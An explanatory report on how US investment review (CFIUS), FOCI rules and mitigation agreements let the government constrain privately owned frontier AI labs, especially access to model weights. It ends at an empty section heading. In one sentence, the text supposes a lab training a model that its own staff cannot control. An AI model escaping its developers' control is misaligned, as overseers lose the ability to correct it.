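# National-security control arrangements over privately owned AI developers

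## What can a government control in a company it does not own?

National-security control arrangements are legal means for a government to constrain a private company whose technology matters to defence or intelligence. A government may block a foreign buyer, decide who can sit on the board, take shares in the company, stop domestic investors from financing a rival country's firms, or refuse to buy a supplier's products. Most of these powers are older than modern AI. Congress put the US review of foreign takeovers into statute in 1988, largely because of concern about Japanese companies buying American defence firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). CFIUS is the interagency body, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for national-security risk.

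The same powers now apply to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Private investors own most of these labs, so a government that wants a say in one usually has to get it without owning the company.

### How control of a company works

Each share in a company normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect a board of directors. The board runs the company, or oversees the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers) who run it from day to day. Many large US companies register in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a company's "business and affairs" unless its charter provides otherwise, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors with or without cause. Shareholders have no right to manage the business themselves, and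 the law textbook on Open Casebook describes even their rights of oversight as "attenuated". However, *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, explains that some major transactions need shareholders' consent as well as the board's.

Contracts can shift power further. The Delaware Code lets a company make contracts with current or prospective shareholders despite the board's general authority. An investor may bargain for a consent right, which lets it block corporate decisions listed in the contract. It may also want information rights, which entitle it to see accounts, plans or technical reports, or a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote.

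A commercial clause can have much the same effect. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition agency, described a contract that required a developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with its own. In effect, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud.

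### Ownership without control

The claim on a company's profits and the power to make its decisions can belong to different people. Under the Delaware Code, a charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A charter may also give one director more votes than another.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this freedom heavily in the plan for a stock-market listing that it filed in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the classes of share:

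- One Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and no claim on profits.
- Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, carry at most 49.9% of the vote between them, however many Anthropic issues.
- One Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Its trustees are "financially disinterested", in the words of Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.
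- Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, have the same economic rights as Class A but no vote except where the law requires one.

Amazon and Google could lose a lot of money on Anthropic without ever having had a vote on who ran it. Shares with unequal voting rights have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, against about 10% over the previous 45 years.

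A state, like a founder, can hold a share with special rights. A golden share, often nominal in value, gives a government consent or appointment rights out of proportion to its economic stake.

Regulators who look for foreign control have therefore had to consider more than ownership percentages. For US investment review, *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide important matters at a company through votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or some other means. Important matters include the sale of the main assets, the closure or relocation of research facilities, the budget, significant contracts, the handling of non-public technical information, and the appointment or dismissal of senior managers.

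In the same regulation's worked examples, control depends little on the size of the stake. A foreign fund with 7% of the votes controls a company if it has the right to terminate the company's significant contracts. A foreign company with 9% has control if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. A foreign company with 20% does not have control if it has signed an irrevocable agreement that keeps it from controlling the business. In one investment partnership, a general partner with 2% has sole control, although two other partners hold 49% each.

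Some vetoes do not count towards control because they protect the value of a minority stake and do not direct the business. Examples are vetoes over selling all of a company's assets or guaranteeing its majority owner's debts. CFIUS decides case by case whether protections outside a short list of this kind count towards control. It can therefore treat the same clause differently in different deals, which leaves investors in some doubt about which rights will count.

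### What a government wants to protect in an AI developer

A lab's most portable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. There may be billions or trillions of them, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The algorithms and training methods that produced the weights are also valuable, and key staff hold much of that knowledge. Without chips and data centres, a lab can neither train a model nor serve one to customers. Governments also worry about data, including their citizens' personal records. A government whose armed forces rely on a model wants the lab to keep supplying it.

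FTC staff had unusually good evidence of how much access an investor can get, because they read internal documents from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and from Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code. At least one let the two sides place employees in each other's teams, and one company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's model outputs.

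Staff removed most of the names before publication, so an outsider cannot match each term to a company. But Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and Microsoft held only an observer seat at OpenAI, which it gave up in 2024. Even so, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that his company would carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

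These investors are American, and the FTC's concern was competition. A foreign investor on the same terms would learn the same things, which is why the US rules reach some stakes that fall well short of control. CFIUS can review a foreign investment in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the investor gains any one of the following:

- access to material non-public technical information;
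- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director;
- a part, beyond voting its shares, in substantive decisions about the technology, the infrastructure or the data.

The text of the rule in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* contains no minimum shareholding. An investor with 1% and an observer seat can therefore fall under review, while a far larger one with no such rights and no control can stay outside it. This is why a small investor with technical access may matter more to a government than a large one without it.

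A passive stake is a shareholding without control, board or observer seats, access to non-public technical information, or a say in key decisions. The definition is fairly lenient. In an example in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information*, a company may tell an investor that it has finished a prototype, provided it gives no technical detail. In an example from the eCFR, a foreign investor in a fund may sit on the fund's advisory board, provided the board does not control the fund's investment decisions and the investor gets no access to the company the fund invests in.

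The Trump administration's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) encourages "passive investments from all foreign persons" (quoted in Mondaq's *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy*).

A very large passive investor may still have influence. The US applies a separate, broader test, foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), to companies that hold classified contracts. The eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* lists remedies that include changing loan agreements, reducing income from foreign sources and clearing problem debt. These are evidently meant for cases where a lender or a big customer could sway a company without a seat on its board. A lab that needs another few billion dollars next year may be open to the same pressure, and a test based on access and board seats could miss it.

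### Six kinds of instrument

The table gives the American version of each instrument. Other governments have their own versions of several.

| Instrument | Who imposes it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a deal | CFIUS reviews; the President can prohibit | A foreign investor gains control of a US business, or gains access, a seat or a say at a sensitive one |
| Conditions on a deal | CFIUS, through a mitigation agreement | The review finds a risk that conditions could reduce |
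| Control of board seats | The agency responsible for the company's security clearance | A company under FOCI needs access to classified information |
| State shareholding | A government department, by agreement with the company | A bargain, such as shares in return for a grant |
| Limits on outward capital or technology | Treasury for investment, mainly Commerce for exports | A US investor backs sensitive work tied to a country of concern, or an exporter wants to send out controlled technology |
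| Exclusion from procurement | The department that buys | A finding that a supplier is a security risk |

A mitigation agreement is a binding contract in which companies accept conditions so that a reviewed deal may proceed. In the US, it is often formally called a "national security agreement". Conditions are much more common than outright refusals. Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions in all, while CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. These figures make the system look slightly more open than it is, because some buyers withdraw before a president has to decide.

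Two FOCI arrangements matter most for board seats. Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner is represented on the board but outnumbered by government-approved outside directors, usually three to the owner's one or two, according to *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from DCSA, the defence agency that supervises cleared companies. Under a proxy agreement, cleared US citizens exercise nearly all of the foreign owner's voting rights.

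An outbound investment rule limits what a country's own investors may finance abroad. According to the text published by WilmerHale (2024), the US rule forbids some transactions and requires investors to notify the government of others, and AI systems are among the technologies it defines. The President has since told officials to consider wider limits on investment in China, including in AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *President Issues National Security Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025).

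A supply-chain-risk designation lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work for it. The supplier can be a US company. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

Deal approval, deal conditions and FOCI board arrangements all require a foreign interest in the company, so they give the government no control over a lab with only domestic owners and backers. Outbound rules restrict where a country's money and technology go, but not most of what a lab does at home. State shareholding and procurement exclusion work on a purely domestic company, but the government's leverage usually comes from something the company wants, such as capital or sales, and companies sometimes decline. The Congressional Research Service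 found that in seven cases in 2025, the parties abandoned a deal because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. Most of the arrangements in the table do little to constrain a lab that takes no foreign money, seeks no classified work and does not need government customers.

### Three different aims

Officials use these instruments for different purposes that are easy to confuse, and an instrument that serves one purpose well may do nothing for another.

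The oldest form of control is keeping foreign investors out. A president may prohibit a deal only on credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens to impair national security, so the law addresses the buyer's conduct and hardly touches the American company's. This control succeeds if a rival state does not get the model weights, the know-how or voting power in the company.

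Securing supply for the state is a separate aim, because a company can fail to deliver even when no foreigner is involved. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the recent US government shareholdings mostly as efforts to secure supply. The government took 15% of MP Materials, which runs the only US rare-earth mine, and 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel to depend less on foreign producers, so these stakes should be judged by whether the companies deliver the minerals and chips.

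Directing what a company does is the most ambitious aim, and showing that a government has achieved it requires stricter evidence, namely that the company did something its board would not otherwise have chosen. Owning shares does not establish this. The government owns shares in Intel but has no seat on its board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, though CSIS's analysts still worry that officials could press companies into decisions that serve policy at shareholders' expense. A say over who sits on the board does not establish it either. Under a proxy agreement, the government approves the people who vote the foreign owner's shares, but they must be disinterested and they run the company on their own judgement, so the agreement keeps the foreign owner out of the boardroom without giving the government a place there.

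A government's aim sometimes changes during a case. The review of Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel began with a question about a Japanese buyer and ended with a national security agreement that gives the US government some rights in the steelmaker.

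## How does the United States review foreign investment in AI companies?

President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975. At first it did little more than observe foreign investment, according to *CFIUS at 50*, a review by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 gave the President power to block a foreign takeover. The provision, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2006), covered only mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could bring an American business under foreign control.

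Congress established the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in law in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six American ports, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended reviews to some minority investments and some purchases of land. AI labs usually raise money by selling minority stakes, so much of the foreign investment in them would have fallen outside the 1988 law.

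### Which AI deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American company, whatever the company's business. Nobody has to show that the company's AI is advanced or dangerous.

Two of the eCFR's examples on control resemble an AI funding round. A foreign company with 13% of the shares and one of seven board seats does not have control if it gets only standard minority protections. Five foreign investors who together hold half the shares have control if they financed the purchase jointly and vote as a bloc. CFIUS also considers whether several investors belong to the same foreign state, so a government cannot count on avoiding a finding of control by splitting a stake among its funds.

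New rights attached to an existing stake can count as a new transaction under the U.S. Code's *§ 4565* (2018), the statute that governs CFIUS. For example, a foreign fund with a passive minority stake in a lab could become subject to review if it negotiated a veto over the lab's budget, even if it bought no more shares.

A foreign investment that does not give the investor control is subject to review only if the business is in one of three sensitive fields. An AI developer could qualify under any of them, but working on AI is not enough by itself.

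- **Critical technology.** The statutory definition does not mention AI or model weights. It borrows from the government's export-control lists, which cover munitions, many civilian goods with military uses, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that officials add over time. A lab qualifies if something it develops is on one of those lists. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the largest closed models to its list, but that May it announced that it would rescind the rule.
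- **Critical infrastructure.** A lab that owns large data centres might qualify, although CFIUS's regulations have to confine this category to infrastructure that is likely to matter to national security. Kirkland & Ellis expect data centres and bulk power systems to draw disproportionate attention from CFIUS in 2026.
- **Personal data.** People tell chatbots about their health and their money. The law covers such data if someone could exploit it in a way that threatens national security.

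Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. CFIUS's annual report for 2025, published in August 2026, describes two exceptions. Investors must file for certain deals, whether or not they would gain control, if the American company makes or develops critical technology. They must also file if a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor and the investor is acquiring a substantial interest in a sensitive business. A sovereign wealth fund that wants a large stake in a lab may therefore have to file even if the lab has no export-controlled product.

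### From filing to decision

The parties can file either a short form, called a declaration, or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion. This last response, which lawyers call a "shoulder shrug" according to the law firm Pillsbury, does not protect the parties from a later review.

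A full notice starts a longer sequence:

1. **Review, up to 45 days.** The Director of National Intelligence has the first 30 days to analyse any threat from the deal.
2. **Investigation, up to 45 more days.** CFIUS normally has to investigate if it finds a threat that nobody has resolved, if a foreign government would gain control, or if a foreign investor would control critical infrastructure in a way that could harm security.
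3. **Extension, 15 days.** CFIUS can extend an investigation once, in "extraordinary circumstances". It did so eight times for notices filed in 2025, against twice the year before.
4. **Presidential decision, 15 days.** The President may suspend or prohibit the deal, or order the investor to sell if it has already closed, and must announce the decision publicly.

Few cases reach the President. CFIUS clears most deals outright and some on condition that the parties sign a mitigation agreement. It refers a deal to the President if it sees a risk that no conditions would resolve, unless the parties abandon the deal first.

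The sequence is supposed to take at most 120 days. But parties running out of time can ask to withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. They did this with 51 of the notices filed in 2025, usually because CFIUS had told them it saw a security risk and they wanted more time to consider its terms. The clock also stops when Congress fails to fund the government, as it did for more than 120 days in total during funding lapses in late 2025 and early 2026. A lab that needs money quickly to buy chips may therefore accept conditions that a company with more time would fight.

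### Reopening a closed deal

Clearance gives the parties a "safe harbor". CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal only in limited circumstances, mainly if a party gave it false or incomplete information, or materially breached a mitigation agreement and no other remedy would be adequate.

A deal that nobody filed has no such protection, and no time limit applies. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the American display maker Jupiter Systems in 2020, and President Trump ordered it to sell in July 2025. HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company, bought semiconductor production assets from EMCORE in 2024, and he ordered it to sell them in January 2026.

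CFIUS searches for unfiled deals in classified reporting, commercial databases, news stories and tips from the public. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. So CFIUS is unlikely to ask for a filing on any one old deal.

Forced sales are also a poor remedy for the loss of an AI model. If an investor copies the model weights in the first month after its purchase and is ordered to sell its shares five years later, it still has the copy.

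### How CFIUS weighs a risk to model weights

Before CFIUS suspends a deal, imposes conditions or refers the case to the President, it must analyse threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the investor's intention and ability to harm national security. Vulnerability refers to weaknesses in the American business that someone could exploit, and consequence is the damage to national security if the investor did exploit them.

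If a foreign fund wanted to buy control of a frontier lab, intelligence analysts would judge the threat by examining the fund's ties to its own government and to third countries, especially China. They would also ask whether anyone behind the fund has the chips and engineers to run a stolen model.

The vulnerability would depend on how many people have access to the model weights, and on whether the new owner could increase that number by appointing managers or sending its own engineers. A single lapse may be enough to lose control of the weights.

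The theft of a lab's model matters less if anyone can download one almost as good than if the lab is a year ahead of everyone else. Current policy takes a similar approach, as the White House's August 2026 science and technology strategy instructs CFIUS to consider "foreign availability", according to the law firm Covington.

A foreign owner could also do harm without stealing anything, by having the lab sell its services to a hostile military or stop supplying American agencies. CFIUS can consider such dangers because the statute's list of factors includes the capacity of domestic industry to meet defence needs.

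CFIUS may accept a mitigation agreement only if it decides the terms resolve its concerns, and it has to consider whether officials can verify and monitor compliance. Compliance is hard to verify for model weights because an inspector can check access logs and confirm that two networks are separate, but can hardly prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Conditions that keep the investor's staff away from the weights from the first day are therefore more useful than a promise not to misuse them.

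In 2025 the Treasury created an Office of Research and Analysis, with its own scientists and engineers, to help make the technical judgements these reviews require. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the office assesses how easily a technology can be transferred and what a foreign buyer would learn from access to it. However, Covington reports that the agencies that make up CFIUS have lost many experienced career staff, and that some mitigation proposals are less well developed as a result.

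### The risk has to come from the deal

Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS may impose conditions to reduce a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". The President's power is similarly limited to cases where the evidence of danger concerns the foreign investor in the deal. The President must also conclude that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, are inadequate to deal with the problem.

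Foreign hackers might be able to steal the weights of a lab with weak security even if it has no foreign shareholders. If a foreign fund offers to buy the lab, CFIUS can consider the weak security, because it makes the fund more dangerous as an owner. CFIUS can require separate networks and stricter access rules, which may also keep out hackers. But if the fund withdraws, CFIUS can impose only the conditions needed to wind up the deal safely. It has no authority to make the lab improve its security later for reasons unrelated to the deal.

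CFIUS can address only risks that arise from a foreign investment, so most AI safety questions fall outside its authority. For example, if an American-owned lab trains a model that helps people build weapons, or that its own staff cannot control, the danger does not come from a foreign investment.

CFIUS's authority generally depends on someone investing in an existing American business. It may therefore not cover a "greenfield" investment, such as a Chinese company opening its own research office in California and hiring engineers from American labs.

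### What Ralls won

Courts cannot review the President's decision to block a deal or the security findings behind it. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two executives of the Chinese manufacturer Sany, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the US Navy used. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and the company sued.

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the ban on judicial review did not prevent a constitutional challenge to the procedure. It found that the government had deprived Ralls of its property without due process. The court said Ralls should have received notice of the proposed action, the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence.

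The ruling gave investors limited protection. The court did not question the President's judgement about security, and Ralls later settled and sold the projects. The government can still withhold classified evidence, which a judge may read without the investor's lawyers present. If an investor were accused of planning to pass model weights to its home government, the important evidence would probably be classified.

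Later litigants have not weakened the President's power much. In their *Petition for Review* (2025), U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel accused President Biden and CFIUS of corrupting the process for political ends, but they eventually got their deal through a negotiated agreement. Suirui's parent group has also lost due-process arguments in a federal district court. Kirkland & Ellis advises companies to assume that their practical remedy is to negotiate with CFIUS.

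### The 2025 caseload

The 2025 figures below come from CFIUS's annual report and the comparisons with 2024 from Kirkland & Ellis.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| All filings | 325 | 347 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 116 (56%) | 114 (55%) |
| Notices withdrawn | 49 | 61 |
| Deals abandoned after withdrawal | 7 | 10 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement or order | 16 | 15 |
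| Notices with any mitigation measure | 25 | 25 |
| Presidential decisions, by year the review began | 2 | 2 |

One deal may produce several filings, such as a declaration, a notice and a second notice, so the number of filings can exceed the number of deals. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but investors from Japan, the UAE and Canada had the most separate deals. Chinese investors evidently withdraw and refile more often.

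Law firms disagree about which deals the two presidential decisions concerned. Pillsbury includes U.S. Steel because President Biden blocked that deal in January 2025. But the parties filed it in 2024, so CFIUS counts it under that year. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* notes that both deals had already closed, which is true of Jupiter Systems and EMCORE but not U.S. Steel.

Sources also give different rates of mitigation, usually 7% or 12%. The lower figure covers only the 15 notices that CFIUS cleared after adopting a mitigation agreement or order. The higher one covers all 25 notices with a mitigation measure of any kind. By Dechert's breakdown, the other ten were:

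- two agreements that dealt with leftover risks after the parties had abandoned a deal;
- five sets of conditions that applied while the parties wound a deal up;
- three interim measures during a review, one of them by negotiation.

Covington probably got 8% by adding the two agreements on abandoned deals to the original 15. The 7% figure better reflects how often a deal goes ahead with conditions attached, but it is slightly low because refiled notices inflate the total. Kirkland & Ellis put the share at 9% when refiled notices are excluded.

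### Different treatment for allied and Chinese investors

In February 2025, President Trump's memorandum *America First Investment Policy* (White House, 2025) changed how officials should apply the statute without changing the statute itself. Officials are to ease restrictions on foreign investors in sensitive businesses in proportion to the investors' "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. An Emirati or Japanese fund can therefore face fewer restrictions if it cuts its ties to Chinese companies.

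The United States also planned a faster review for investors from allied countries. The Treasury started a pilot in 2025 and, in its February 2026 *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, asked for comments on a permanent version. To qualify, investors would need a record of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance history and few links to adversary countries, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*.

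Covington finds that the pilot requires a lot from investors and has not yet made reviews noticeably faster or more predictable. CFIUS asked for a full notice after 26% of declarations in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. This increase is little evidence of an easier process for investors from allied countries, who file most declarations.

The evidence of a change is better in cases about personal data, where the Justice Department usually takes the lead. The department sought mitigation in 14% of its cases in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half its average over the previous five years. Covington attributes this decline partly to new leadership and partly to a separate data-security programme. The decline could help an investor from an allied country in a chatbot company whose main sensitivity is its users' data.

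The policy is to use every available legal instrument, including CFIUS, to keep Chinese investors out of American technology and other strategic sectors. The memorandum also calls for mitigation agreements with investors from adversary countries to consist of specific steps that a company can finish by a deadline, rather than open-ended obligations. A Chinese buyer may now have no route to approval if a risk needs permanent monitoring, as access to model weights probably would.

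The White House also wants more power over greenfield investments and wants to restrict adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". It intended to consult Congress about this. According to Covington, expanding CFIUS's authority over critical technology was still a plan in August 2026.

Dechert points out that the number of mitigation agreements began to fall before President Trump returned to office, so it is too early to credit the policy with the decline.

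### What is public about AI cases

CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including the fact that the parties have filed. Only the President's decisions must be public. Presidents have prohibited several deals involving semiconductors, but none involving a developer of AI models.

Publicly known cases include two involving AI chip companies. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in the start-up Rain AI. In March 2025 the chipmaker Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared a minority stake for G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi.

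HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) describes the public annual report as "unclassified and anonymized". The report has no category for AI, so an AI developer might appear under software publishing, computer systems design, computing infrastructure or scientific research. Those categories account for 58 of the 200 non-real-estate notices in 2025, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the 58 involved AI. The report also omits the terms of individual mitigation agreements, so CFIUS could have imposed strict conditions on a foreign investor in a frontier lab without the public learning of it.

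Congress requires an annual assessment of whether any country has a coordinated strategy to buy American critical-technology companies. For 2025, CFIUS said it could not publicly give even a meaningful summary of the assessment. Congressional leaders and members of certain committees can ask for a classified briefing on a finished case, but they and their staff must keep the details confidential.

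## How do security agreements and proxy boards limit an owner's control?

CFIUS keeps its mitigation agreements confidential, but most of one long draft is public. TikTok, a video app then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, negotiated the draft with U.S. officials and later filed it in a lawsuit, but the government never signed it. The August 23, 2022 version appears, with redactions, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024).

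### What the clauses of a mitigation agreement do

Most agreements are probably much simpler than TikTok's. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), recent examples required companies to set up a security committee, appoint a government-approved security officer or director, pay for independent audits, and get permission before the foreign investor increased its stake or rights. Companies also have little time to bargain. Dechert reports that under rules the Treasury issued in November 2024, CFIUS can demand a substantive answer to its proposed terms within three business days and reject the filing if none arrives.

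The TikTok draft has a version of nearly every clause CFIUS uses. It would have created a new American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to take over the sensitive work of handling American users' data and doing anything that depended on it, such as deciding which videos to promote. ByteDance would have had to pay for the subsidiary but would have been barred from trying to influence its management, except where the agreement allowed it.

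Three "security directors" would make up the subsidiary's whole board. Each would have to be a US citizen with no other nationality, be eligible for a security clearance, and have no past or present ties to ByteDance. The companies would nominate them, and the monitoring agencies (the CFIUS departments that enforce an agreement) would have 21 days to object. The agencies could also order the companies to remove a director within two days for serious failures. ByteDance could not dismiss a director without the agencies' written consent.

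Directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. These three directors would have had to put US national security first, "as determined by" the monitoring agencies, and the subsidiary second. Ama Adams, a partner at Ropes & Gray, said in 2023 that the inspection rights and the outside monitor were fairly typical, but that she had never seen a clause on allegiance to the United States go so far.

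Senior managers also had to be US citizens living in the country, and could not report to anyone at ByteDance. The agencies could reject them too. The subsidiary could employ foreigners as ordinary staff, but the agencies could veto the transfer of any ByteDance employee who was not a resident US citizen. The subsidiary also needed written consent to hire anyone who had worked for ByteDance in the previous year.

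A security officer would check compliance from inside the subsidiary, with access to the buildings, systems and meetings the job required. The officer answered only to a committee of the three directors and had to report any possible violation to the government within a day.

The draft's limits on data covered almost everything TikTok collected from American users, including their typing rhythm, but exempted public posts, some engineering and business data, and records of in-app purchases.

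Source code was harder to separate because ByteDance's engineers would keep writing it. *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024), which supported TikTok in court, describes the solution. Oracle, the American cloud company, would inspect the code, build the app from it and deliver the app to the app stores itself, so that ByteDance could not make changes after the inspection. Oracle would also host and test the recommendation engine, the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees.

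An outside monitor would attend every board meeting. The subsidiary would pay the monitor, but the monitor would owe a duty to the government and send it an annual summary that the companies could not see. The agencies could demand an independent audit once a year and inspect offices and servers in the United States on one day's notice, or without notice in an emergency.

The final sanction was a shutdown, which Fortune (2024) and others called a "kill switch". Under the main clause, the companies had three days to cut off American users after any of twelve failures, such as denying Oracle access to the code or releasing an update that Oracle had not inspected. Only the agencies could let the service resume. The clause applied only after one of these failures and gave officials no general power to close the app, although Aaronson and colleagues write that CFIUS or Oracle could have turned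 TikTok off "at any time".

ByteDance also had to give up the defence that Chinese law had prevented it from complying. If it could not get a Chinese approval it needed to meet its obligations, the app would go offline in the United States.

CFIUS could adapt most of these clauses to an AI lab by replacing "user data" with "model weights". The inspection clause would be the hardest to adapt, because engineers can read source code line by line but cannot yet reliably tell from a model's weights everything the model will do. Controlling who has access to the weights would therefore be easier than detecting whether a foreign owner had tampered with them.

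### Boards for companies with classified contracts

DCSA runs the FOCI system for classified contracts under a federal rule, 32 CFR 117.11. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has power over its management or operations that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. Such a company cannot get a facility clearance until it has dealt with that influence, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

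DCSA has five standard arrangements and can adapt them to each company. The table, based mainly on DCSA's guide, describes them from mildest to most severe.

| Arrangement | Foreign holder's position | Who chooses the directors | What the holder may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few shares to elect a director | Shareholders, as usual | How to vote its own shares |
| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no effective control | The holder names its director; DCSA vets the outside directors | Its votes, and a say in business matters through its director |
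| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | The owner names one or two directors; DCSA vets three outside directors | Business matters, while the outside directors monitor its decisions |
| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | DCSA approves three proxy holders, who sit on the board and elect any other directors | Five major matters only |
| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | DCSA approves three trustees, who do the same | The same five matters |

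Proxy holders need the owner's approval for five matters: selling all or a substantial part of the company's assets, pledging its stock, merging or reorganising, dissolving, and filing for bankruptcy. They decide everything else themselves. A voting trust differs mainly in that the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees, so it matters little which arrangement is ranked as more intrusive. Corporate Compliance Insights ranks the proxy agreement as the more intrusive of the two.

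An older edition of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), calls the first three arrangements "mitigation" and the last two "negation", because the owner gives up most of its rights under the last two.

A board resolution is little more than a formal statement in which the board identifies the foreign shareholder and its shares, and certifies that the company can keep classified information from that shareholder.

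The other four arrangements require a government security committee, according to ISI Defense, a consultancy for defence contractors. Despite its name, this is a permanent committee of the company's board and contains no government officials. Its members are the outside directors (or the proxy holders or trustees) and any directors who are also cleared company officers. It oversees everything classified or export-controlled.

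None of the arrangements lets the foreign owner see classified or export-controlled information without authorisation. Under a special security agreement, the owner's directors can see ordinary business information, and the committee decides how much notice the owner must give before routine visits. A proxy agreement rules out routine business visits. Both agreements require the company to have a plan for controlling its emails, calls and video meetings with the owner.

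Outside directors owe the company the ordinary duties of a director and must also protect it from its owner. ISI Defense describes this dual role as a source of friction with the rest of the board.

A company faces fewer restrictions on classified work if its owner gives up more control. Under a special security agreement, the company may need a formal finding that its access to top-secret and other especially sensitive information would not harm the national interest. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, it does not need this finding and can compete for any classified contract. All three arrangements expire after five years.

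### A foreign shareholder in an AI lab

Suppose an American AI lab has a classified contract to adapt its model for an intelligence agency. It has two sets of weights, one for its commercial model and one for a version it trained further on classified data. The second set would presumably be classified as well.

If a foreign fund owns 8% of a lab and has no board seat, a board resolution is a suitable arrangement. The lab's managers decide who can access the commercial weights, under the supervision of its ordinary board, and cleared staff protect the classified version as they would at any American contractor. The fund's shares give it no right to either version of the weights. But DCSA considers all the circumstances, so it might ask for more than a resolution if the fund also supplied most of the lab's chips or had a contract for technical access.

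**The fund owns 30% and names one director.** A security control agreement fits if the fund does not effectively control the lab. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation that owns 25% and has a right to board representation. The government security committee decides who can access the classified weights, and the fund's director has no part in that decision. The managers and the full board still make decisions about the commercial weights. The fund's director can argue for sharing them with the fund, but the other directors can refuse. If the fund could also veto the budget or senior appointments, DCSA might find that the fund effectively controls the lab and require a special security agreement.

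If the fund owned the whole lab, DCSA would choose between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement or voting trust. Under a special security agreement, the committee controls the classified weights, but the owner still has a say in the commercial business. It could press the lab to copy the commercial weights to the owner's servers, unless export controls or a CFIUS agreement prevented this. Under a proxy agreement, the three proxy holders make decisions about both the classified and commercial weights. The owner could probably block a sale of the weights, because they are a substantial part of the lab's assets, but could not order the lab to hand over a copy.

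A proxy company must also be able to operate as an independent business, which would be difficult for a lab that relied on its owner for chips or billions of dollars a year. The owner might prefer to put the classified contract into a small subsidiary with a proxy board and keep the main lab outside the arrangement. The owner would then still control the commercial weights.

In most of these cases, FOCI rules protect the less valuable set of weights. The rules are meant to keep government secrets from a foreign owner, and a lab's most capable commercial model may contain none. A government worried about the commercial weights would also need a CFIUS agreement, which can cover them directly, or a proxy board over the whole lab.

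### The plan to cover unclassified defence contracts

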